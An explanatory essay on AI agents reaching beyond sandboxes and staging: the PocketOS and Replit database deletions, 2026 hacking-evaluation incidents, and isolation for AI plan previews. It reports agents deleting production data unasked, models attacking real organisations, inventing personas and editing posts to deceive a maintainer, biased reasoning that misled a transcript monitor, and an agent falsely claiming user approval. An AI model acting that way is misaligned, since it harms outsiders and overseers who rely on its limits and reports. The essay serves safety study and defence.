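At the pumping station, an engineer can check whether the office copy can reach the pumps by looking for a cable. A company that rents computers from a cloud provider often has no such cable. Its staging and production systems may belong to the same account, and staff manage both by sending requests to the same address. The provider uses the credential sent with each request to decide what that request may do.

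Suppose a program running in staging can read *n* credentials, *k*₁ to *k*ₙ, and *P*(*k*) is the set of actions that the provider permits to anyone holding credential *k*. The program can then take any action in the combined set:

*R* = *P*(*k*₁) ∪ *P*(*k*₂) ∪ … ∪ *P*(*k*ₙ)

Staging is isolated only if *R* contains no action that changes production, so a single credential that works on the live database is enough to break the isolation. Suppose each of 40 keys scattered through a firm's files has an independent 2% chance of working on production unnoticed. The chance that at least one does is about 55%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a firm has to check every key a program could find, including those the program was never supposed to use.

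### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS hosted its data with the cloud provider Railway.

Crane, the founder, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He had given the agent a routine task in the staging environment. When it ran into a credential that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, though no one had asked it to delete anything. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains. The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, and Railway's system carried it out at once. Crane put the time at nine seconds.

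The volume held the production database. Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups in the same place and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. The newest other copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

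Railway still had copies of the three months of data that early reports, among them 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, treated as lost. It kept these copies elsewhere for disasters such as the loss of a data centre. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said it had recovered all the data. Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by then. The permanent loss was therefore small, but for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

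Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by action, environment or resource, so every token gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, and that this one had the widest scope available. He conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access.

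Both may be partly right. Apart from a separate sign-in method for outside applications, the limits Abdelwahab listed restrict where a token works, not which actions it permits. PocketOS presumably needed to change domains for its live service, so a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the production database. Such a token would have kept the agent out of staging, the only place it was supposed to work. To rule out the deletion, Railway would have had to offer a token that could only edit domains.

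A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program, as the agent's was, took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes and now delays the deletion of backups too.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, this was close to a mode error, because the agent deleted what it took for a staging volume. The reply is weak evidence, since a language model can give a plausible account of an earlier action even when the account is false. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explained why a production volume's identifier appeared during staging work.

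The agent also listed rules it had broken. The one it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user requests them. Deleting a volume through Railway is not a git command, so the agent may have broken the rule's intent more than its wording. Crane said his project also had its own safety rules, but no written instruction could have stopped Railway from accepting the token.

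### Replit and the shared database

Nine months earlier, an agent made by the coding platform Replit had deleted a live database without having to look for a key. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was using Replit to build an application. According to The Stack, he posted on 18 July 2025 that the agent had deleted the entire database during a code freeze, when he had ordered it to change nothing.

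Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. The agent could do this because development and production were not separate. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of an article by Replit, describes a single database that both originally shared. Users could test a change to their data only by changing the live data. This case resembles Bellingham more than PocketOS, although a user might reasonably have thought that a development environment was safe for experiments.

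The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data himself, according to The Weekly Swarm. SaaStr later explained that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

Replit began to introduce separate databases within days, at first as a trial version, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. It also promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, programs find their database through a setting called DATABASE_URL, which points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published application. The same code can therefore run in both places without modification.

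The separation cannot be complete, because users build an application in order to publish it. When they first publish, they can choose to copy development data into production, and Replit warns them to do this only if the data are safe for live use. A mistake made in development can now reach customers when the user publishes, but publishing, unlike the deletion, is a step the user takes knowingly.

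### A careless agent or a badly scoped key

People blamed these losses on the agents' recklessness in ignoring a freeze or deleting something nobody had asked them to delete. They also blamed the access that made this possible, since somebody had given the agents access to live data or left a powerful token where they could use it. Both explanations are true, so it is more useful to ask which single change would have prevented each loss if everything else had stayed the same.

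| Single change | PocketOS, 2026 | Replit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that asks before deleting anything | Would have prevented the loss | Would have prevented the loss |
| A separate database for development | No help by itself, since the agent was already working in staging | Would have prevented the loss, if the agent had no key to the live one |
| A token that could only edit domains | Would have prevented this deletion | Irrelevant, since the agent already had access to the live database |
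| A 48-hour delay before a volume's deletion becomes final | Would have allowed PocketOS to undo it quickly | Little use if the agent deleted data inside the database, not the volume |

A more careful agent is the only change in the table that would have prevented both losses. The users had already tried to make that change, so it is a weaker reason to blame the agents than it seems. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, and Crane had written safety rules and chosen what he described as the most capable model available. Neither could confirm beforehand that the agent would comply. PocketOS could, however, have tested its token's permissions on an empty volume.

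The badly scoped credential better explains the loss at PocketOS. The token would have worked equally well for a thief who copied the file or an employee who pasted the wrong identifier into a script. In the Replit case, the credential was not too broad in the same sense, because an agent building an application needs to be able to change its database. The fault was that the agent could change the live database.

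The agent's conduct still matters, because it affects how likely a forgotten key is to cause harm. A person who gets an access error during a staging task will usually ask a colleague. The PocketOS agent instead searched unrelated files until it found a token that worked. If Railway had rejected the domain token, the agent might have stopped or might have looked for another. Limiting one token's permissions prevents a deletion made with that token, but a firm that uses such agents has to treat every credential in its files as one that an agent may try.

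Crane complained that Railway had not asked for any confirmation, even typing the word "DELETE". An agent that could write the request could also have typed the word. Crane recognised this, and his list of remedies included a confirmation that an agent could not complete, such as approval by text message. As with a second officer's approval in Hawaii, this would work only if the message showed what was about to happen, so Railway would have to send the message and identify the volume in it as the production database.

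## AI models that attacked real systems during evaluations

The agents at PocketOS and Replit damaged data that belonged to the people they were working for. In evaluations during 2026, testers asked other AI models to attack invented companies, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations that had no part in the tests.

### Capture the flag

In a capture-the-flag evaluation, testers hide secret information, called the flag, on a machine in a made-up network. They give the model a fictional scenario and tell it to break in and retrieve the flag, without prescribing a method. AI companies use the results to judge how much damage a model could do if misused and which safeguards it needs before release. To measure the model's full ability, they usually switch off the filters that block cyberattacks in the released product, which leaves isolation as the main protection for everyone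 outside the test.

Anthropic ran some of these evaluations in environments from a security firm called Irregular. The prompts instructed the model to find a way in, wrongly stated that it could not reach the internet, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Internet access was open because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two firms.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 23 July, Anthropic began checking its own records and stopped all its cyber evaluations. Among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, it found six that had led to break-ins. By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to contact two victims, neither of which had noticed anything.

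Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a seventh run, from January. The first search had missed it along with a whole set of transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

OpenAI (2026) reported a similar case in another Irregular evaluation. The prompt again stated that the model had no internet access, and the invented target's name happened to match a real domain. The model broke into the real website, then found and used credentials for operating it. According to OpenAI, Irregular found that the effects did not appear to go beyond the site's own data.

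### Four incidents

Anthropic groups its seven runs into four incidents, each involving a different model. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in the chat application of an invented company. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without success, then found a real company with almost the same name. The model broke in, downloaded every user's email address, read chat histories and deleted an account. In its written reasoning, it described the website and its 433 users as real, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and the site was reachable from the exercise network. Three other runs attacked the same company, and none of the four stopped when the model recognised that the company was real.

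Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, and wait for the fictional company to install it. It took hundreds of actions trying to get the account it needed, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because its machines showed a date in 2026. The date was poor evidence, since any model used for long enough will see dates later than those in its training data.

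PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside machines had already installed it. All probably belonged to security companies that scan new software for malware. Mythos 5 misidentified the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise and used credentials from one of them to enter a real company's database.

The third model was an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. The model searched for the machine, reached the internet and ran a long series of tests to check whether the internet it had reached was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It then broke into a neighbouring system, which it took for another competitor's target. When it recognised the name of a real company, it declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking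 it.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's software blocked the command, and seven later attempts also failed. It eventually broke into an outside organisation's machine, changed settings there and read one person's private information. It continued until it had used up its token budget. It considered only once in the transcript that the machines might be unrelated to the exercise.

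Mythos 5 and the research model treated the real internet as a simulation, the reverse of the mistake Hawaii's officer made when he took a drill for an attack. The two Opus models were instead wrong about scope. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real, and the early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. Telling these two models truthfully that they had internet access might therefore not have stopped them.

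### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and alignment is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. The models had false information about their surroundings, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to believe that what they found was a simulation. Anthropic was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three models then known to be involved, had stopped by itself.

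Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew this judgment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, which meant interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they were already doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

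If the July explanation is right, and a model attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated, then evidence that they were real should have made it attack less. To test this, Anthropic's researchers cut off the original transcripts at a chosen point, edited the clues the model could see, and let it continue from there many times. Another model simulated the outside world's responses, so nobody was at risk.

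Clues that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. Adding such clues just before the model committed to the PyPI plan raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, the same as without them. Only an explicit line identifying the host as live and on the public internet made it abandon its original route to publishing the package. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to publish in 22% of replays.

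The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth responded differently:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Continued to engage with the real company in 69% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | A domain record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
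| Research model | None, from the point where it had originally stopped | Backed off in 5.5% of replays |
| Research model | The real company's name replaced by an invented one | Backed off in 0% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | Backed off in 100% |

The July explanation therefore fits the research model best. Its behaviour depended on whether it thought the company was real, although it needed a blunt statement to stop reliably. Opus 4.7's behaviour depended mainly on whether it had permission.

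The 5.5% figure also makes the research model's decision to stop much less reassuring than Anthropic had found it. Each replay covered up to ten further actions. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of backing off in every ten actions, it would still be attacking after 120 more actions in about half of such runs. Anthropic pointed out that the chances may not be independent. A model that has reasoned its way past one warning may reason its way past the next in the same way, and might never stop.

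A further experiment helps explain some of this persistence. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had read the reminder three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two models it studied in depth. Stating the scope once, at the start of a run of nearly 2,000 actions, is therefore unlikely to be enough.

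### What a stated belief is worth

The models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. This claim could have been a sincere and reasonable belief, a sincere but biased one, or a pretext.

To test whether Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence reasonably during its incident, Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated incoming evidence as real in 1% of its actions, treated it as part of the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in the rest. For the period when the research model was deliberately investigating the question, copies without context judged 66% of the outputs to be probably real, while the model itself had clearly treated the evidence as real in 31% of its actions.

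Some of that gap is justified. The copies had not read a prompt that denied internet access, and they had a direct question to answer. A model that relies on its prompt should need more evidence to conclude that the internet is real. To use invented numbers, suppose the starting odds are 1,000 to 1 against the internet being real, and each new sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent signs would bring the odds to about even, and twenty would make them about 1,000 to 1 in favour. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, so an unbiased reader of the evidence should have concluded early on that the internet was real.

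The signs are not fully independent, because a perfect copy of the internet would produce all of them. The research model adopted the theory that it was in such a copy. No amount of ordinary evidence can refute this theory, but it is very unlikely to begin with, since nobody would build a copy of the internet for an exercise. When the researchers challenged the research model about its reasoning, it acknowledged at least some bias every time.

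Mythos 5 answered the same kind of question less consistently. Shortly after committing to publish the package, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to 88% of replays. By the time it published, the figure was close to zero, even though the model had seen much more evidence by then. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note that no operator would read, compared with 13% otherwise.

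In one replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it replied that the chance was really 1% to 2% or less. Neither number justifies the attack. Weighing harms and benefits as in the Hawaii case, a 5% chance justifies it only if breaking into a real company is less than 19 times as bad as solving the exercise is good. At 1%, the limit is 99 times. Since the exercise only produces a test score, it is hard to argue that a real break-in falls under even the higher limit. When researchers pressed Mythos 5 in this way, it stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7% of cases. In 56%, it went back to asserting that the environment was certainly simulated.

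It is harder to establish whether the belief was a pretext. Anthropic also used a tool that translates the numbers the model computes internally, as it reads and writes, into a written description. At 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation, the description referred to something real, though the surrounding text did not. Using a second tool, Anthropic found slightly more internal signs of uncertainty in such passages than in comparable ones (11.6% against 8.2%).

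Those signals are weak because the translating tool sometimes makes things up, and a description such as "building a justification" may only reflect that the model was writing one. Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive by themselves, and it found no evidence in Mythos 5's written reasoning that the model knew it was being dishonest. The experiments with edited clues and isolated outputs provide much stronger evidence. They establish a bias but don't settle whether the model was in any sense aware of it.

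Mythos 5's biased belief that everything was simulated also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, in which another model reads transcripts after the event and flags dangerous conduct. Given the full transcript, the system flagged about 1% of the actions. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the system flagged about 50%.

### Repeating the attacks in a simulation

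Seven runs are too few to show how often a model would behave like this, so Anthropic built an automated test. In it, one model invents a capture-the-flag exercise with no solution inside its stated scope, and a realistic simulated internet. Anthropic ran 150 trials and counted those in which the model being tested did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system.

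Mythos 5 attacked real systems in 82% of its evaluation runs. In the same kind of exercise, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12%.

Anthropic cautions against taking the percentages at face value. The model that runs the test tries to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. In every run with a severely harmful action, the tested model had stated that at least some of what it encountered was fake, and this time it was right. If the test contained signs that it was fake, such as messages that did not sound human, the model's conclusion was justified and the result is less worrying.

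Mythos 5's belief that the test was simulated is not a reason to dismiss the results, because it was equally sure of this when it was on the real internet. In 24% of its harmful runs in the test, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. A model that can't reliably tell a simulation from reality should not treat its belief that it is in a simulation as permission to act harmfully.

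The behaviour also occurred outside hacking exercises. In a second test, Anthropic gave models ordinary coding and data tasks that they could complete only by crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic still thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack and the released product has more safeguards.

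### An evaluation with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

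In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another company's model had left in public, and set up a server that exposed attack code to the internet, but the attempt failed.

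On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and shut everything down within about an hour. They were monitoring the network in general but not the evaluation itself.

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. Its sandbox was meant to protect AISI's other systems, and it did. AISI intended the models to attack only the simulated networks, but had no technical barrier to stop them from attacking real systems on the internet.

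The clarity of the models' instructions is disputed. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but did not explain how the models could use the internet. Schneier read the published prompt and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes and had not broken any rules. He is right about the wording, but a person given a list of networks to attack would understand that a stranger's software project was not on it, and few people would need to be told not to invent colleagues to deceive the maintainer.

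Some prompts also contained the wrong instructions, which made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. AISI thinks this may have encouraged the models to look outside those limits, but some runs went out of scope even with the right instructions.

Unlike Anthropic's incidents, this exercise tested different models under similar conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. If the choice of model made no difference, the chance that Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions would be about 1 in 3,000. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a difference between models, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public notes offering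 to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). When the transcript of a long task grows too long for a model to handle, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added statements to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then let the model continue in a simulation.

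After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every trial. Adding an instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 trials.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's experiment, where one plain statement ended the original attack every time. The difference may be due to placement, since Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, while AISI put its additions in a summary of past work. That would fit the momentum effect, though the two teams were also replaying different incidents.

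A clear example from the investigation supports Anthropic's diagnosis of biased reasoning. The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI planted for the exercise. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so it isn't evidence either way. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the model carry on. Random carelessness would have produced some errors in the other direction.

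Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Four of the models appear in Anthropic's test too:

| Model | Severely harmful action in Anthropic's test | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did far worse than the other models in both tests. For the two newer models, the two tests' results differ by a factor of 30 or more, partly because Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, including the use of a fake identity, while AISI's figure covers only the last stage of one kind of attack. Neither column can be used to estimate how a model would behave in real use. The low figures may also be too low, because the newer Claude models more often recognised that their conduct was being tested.

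### Faulty environment or faulty model

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* presents Anthropic's incidents as a problem with one supplier of evaluations rather than four separate failures of models. This explains why break-ins at different AI companies happened in one firm's environments, and why the models could do any damage. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

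Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, takes a similar view of the AISI case. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. She thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the decisions of the people who equipped the models and gave them access. Anthropic's own experiments also support her view. When the researchers gave the internal research model a way to end the task without penalty, the model used it in every replay that started where its target had disappeared. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to stop eight times. Testers had left both models with an impossible task and no way to end it.

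Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, draws the opposite lesson from the same events. He told Stokel-Walker that AI companies have billions of dollars' worth of reasons to prevent such behaviour "and they still can't do it". He takes its occurrence in models from several developers as a sign that the problem is hard to fix. AISI's tests lend some support to this view. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of its runs, although it usually stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

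Mythos 5 behaved much worse than other models in the same exercises, and evidence about real victims had little effect on it. The faulty environment cannot explain either fact, but a fault in the models can. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but it found two likely contributors in the model's training.

Models learn many of their skills in simulations. During training, Mythos 5 sometimes excused reckless acts by correctly noting that the website it was using was a mock-up. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Such episodes made up about 0.025% of its training and became rarer as training went on, so training does not seem to have rewarded them directly. But a model that has spent most of its time in simulations may come to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure.

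The second is Anthropic's decision to leave out some training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it more usable. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

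The two readings are compatible, because the attacks depended on both what the environment let the models reach and what the models did with that access. The readings still lead to different priorities. In an evaluation, securing the environment has to come first, because no one yet knows how the model will behave. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Outside evaluations, the model's conduct matters more, because an agent needs real access to do real work, and no one can seal it off from everything it might damage.

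Most of the evidence so far comes from the organisations involved. Anthropic examined its own models, and AISI examined an incident in its own evaluation. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently with access to transcripts and staff. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on either set of incidents.

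Two other METR publications are easy to mistake for such findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report, based only on that report. METR (2026) stated that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

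## How an AI plan preview could act on the world

A plan preview simulates an AI-generated plan to predict its effects before anyone approves its execution. People who preview a plan hope to carry it out, so the preview often runs close to the equipment the plan would control. In the hacking exercises of 2026, by contrast, testers never intended the models' plans to affect anything real.

In this invented example, a water utility pumps treated water up to a reservoir above a town. Each of its two pumps moves 300 cubic metres an hour. The town uses 250 cubic metres an hour from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. and 100 an hour overnight. The reservoir holds 6,000 cubic metres, and the utility keeps at least 1,500 in reserve for fires and burst mains. Electricity is cheaper at night, so an AI proposes running both pumps from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and neither during the day.

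A simulator previews the schedule hour by hour. If *V* is the volume in the reservoir, *n* the number of pumps running and *d* the town's demand for the hour, then:

*V*(*t* + 1) = *V*(*t*) + 300*n*(*t*) − *d*(*t*)

The reservoir holds 1,800 cubic metres at 10 p.m., gains 500 an hour overnight and reaches 5,800 by morning. It then loses 250 an hour and is back at 1,800 by the next evening. It never overflows or falls into the reserve, so the duty engineer could reasonably approve the schedule.

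### Proposing, evaluating and executing

In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler argued for splitting consequential work into separate roles instead of giving it to a single opaque agent that plans in private and then acts. Generative models produce many different proposals, independent critics help people choose among them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and under monitoring. The agents that execute a plan need a readable description of it, which people may also be able to inspect. Drexler accepted that a single agent may be fine for driving a car or playing a board game, but he thought separate roles suited larger projects, such as building a factory.

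David Dalrymple used the same term for a more mathematical design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, posted in December 2022. He later directed Safeguarded AI, a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme's central idea is to accept an AI's plan only if it comes with a proof that the plan satisfies a formal safety requirement in an explicit model of the world. For the utility, the proof might show that *V* never falls below 1,500 in the simulated reservoir. It would hold for the real reservoir only as far as the equation describes the actual pumps and demand.

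Giving the roles different names does not make either design safe. Drexler noted that one highly capable model could fill all of them. If the utility tells a model to evaluate schedules but leaves it with the password for the pumps, only the instruction keeps it from running a schedule. The program that previews a plan should therefore have no credential, connection or code that would let it carry the plan out.

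Isolation failures matter more for previews than for most software, because previews mostly run plans that nobody will approve. Suppose the AI proposes 50 schedules every night and the engineer picks one. The other 49 may include schedules that would empty the reservoir, and the purpose of the preview is to find those. If one preview in 100,000 reached the real pumps, the chance of this happening at least once in a year would be about 17%, and the schedule would almost certainly be one the engineer would not have picked.

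### The pull towards live data

The accuracy of the utility's forecast depends on its starting volume and its estimate of demand. If hot weather raises daytime demand by 10%, the reservoir ends the day at 1,400 cubic metres, which is below the reserve. An engineer working from last week's figures would approve the schedule anyway. The obvious improvement is to connect the simulator to the level sensor and the town's flow meters.

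Kritzinger and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, classified simulations of equipment by the direction in which data flow automatically.

| Kind | From plant to simulation | From simulation to plant | At the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital model | By hand | By hand | An engineer types in the reservoir level and later copies the chosen schedule into the control system |
| Digital shadow | Automatic | By hand | Sensors update the simulator, but an engineer still copies the schedule |
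| Digital twin | Automatic | Automatic | Sensors update the simulator, and changes in the simulator reach the pumps |

They found that publications often used "digital twin" for all three, so the utility can't tell from a product's name whether the software can change anything at the plant.

A digital shadow receives live data from a utility's pumps but does not automatically send anything back. That is enough for a preview, because a return path to the pumps would not improve the forecast. But a utility that already uses a digital twin to control its pumps has a well-calibrated simulator with the return path built in, and buying a second one just for previews would look wasteful.

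### Five routes to the pumps

An AI model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "start pump 2". During a preview, some program has to send each call to a simulator instead of the pump controller. If that program is set to the wrong mode, the call starts a real pump.

The documentation for laborchestrator describes a feature of the laboratory standard SiLA 2 that switches a server between "Simulation Mode" and "Real Mode" by command. The server can enter simulation only after its hardware has stopped or reached a safe state, which prevents a moving arm from being abandoned halfway. But it can leave simulation at any time, so one mistaken command can send every later call to real hardware. Apache PLC4X's *Simulated* describes a safer arrangement for industrial controllers, in which the simulated driver keeps an imaginary device in the program's own memory and never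 opens a connection.

In documented incidents, test commands have reached real targets. In Kaohsiung, a practice launch order went to a live missile. After a misconfiguration in Irregular's environments, AI models' attacks reached real organisations.

A preview that only reads from the plant can also disturb it. Suppose the simulator requests pump 2's maximum flow, and the pump's controller measures this by running the pump at full speed for a minute, which moves 5 cubic metres of water. Fifty previews in one evening would move 250 cubic metres, so the reservoir would start the night at 2,050 instead of 1,800 and overflow before morning. A read-only credential would not prevent this, because it limits which requests the controller accepts, not what the controller does to answer them. Duggan documented a case of the same fault, in which a robotic arm swung round during a network scan.

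AI tools often depend on labels to identify such requests. OpenAI says its coding agent, Codex, can ask for approval when a connected tool is labeled as having side effects. It always asks when the tool is labeled destructive, even if the tool is also labeled read-only. This handles contradictory labels sensibly, but it can't help much if a pump controller's author never thought to label its self-test as a side effect.

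A preview could also act on the world through a digital twin's return path, which carries commands from the twin to the real equipment. Many systems for connected equipment store the state that each device should be in and send commands until the device matches. If a preview sets the stored state of pump 2 to "on" to see what would happen, the synchronising program detects that the real pump is off and starts it. Both programs work correctly, but the pump starts because nobody cut the return path during the preview. This route is inferred, not documented. The nearest documented case is the radar test of March 1980, in which a computer matched a simulated target to a real one and sent the result to NORAD.

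A job can also outlast the preview that created it. To check that the control system will accept the new schedule, the preview might submit a job that starts both pumps at 10 p.m., then delete the job. If the preview crashes at 9:30, before the deletion, the job stays in the queue and starts the pumps at 10. Like Power Peg, the leftover job is dormant code, and the protection that failed is the absence of code. No documented preview has started equipment this way, but in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise of July 2026, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had created.

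Finally, another program may treat a forecast as an instruction. Suppose the simulator saves its results in a shared database, where one row reads "10 p.m., pumps 1 and 2 on", and the pump scheduler carries out the newest row. Either the simulator didn't label the row as a forecast, or the scheduler ignored the label. Knight Capital's rehearsal data led to real price quotes in this way in October 2011.

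*8.3.7.5 SimulationMode method*, part of an OPC Foundation industrial standard for machine vision, requires the sending system to mark every result produced in simulation mode with a simulation flag. The utility would still have to make sure that its pump scheduler checks the flag.

### Approving one plan and running another

Even if nothing leaks during the preview, the utility may execute something other than what the engineer approved. Suppose she approves "run both pumps overnight", and the agent executing the plan takes "overnight" to end at 7 a.m. The extra hour adds a net 350 cubic metres and takes the reservoir to 6,150, which is over its capacity. Her approval fails to prevent this because the phrase she approved permitted more than one schedule.

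A reply in the forum thread *AI implementing plans without acceptance* confirms a bug in Cursor, a widely used coding agent, in which Plan Mode went straight to implementation. The AI also falsely claimed that the user had written a message asking it to implement the plan. If a system looks for approval in the same conversation that the model writes in, the model can supply the approval itself. The approval has to come through a channel the model can't write to, such as a button whose result goes directly to the executing program.

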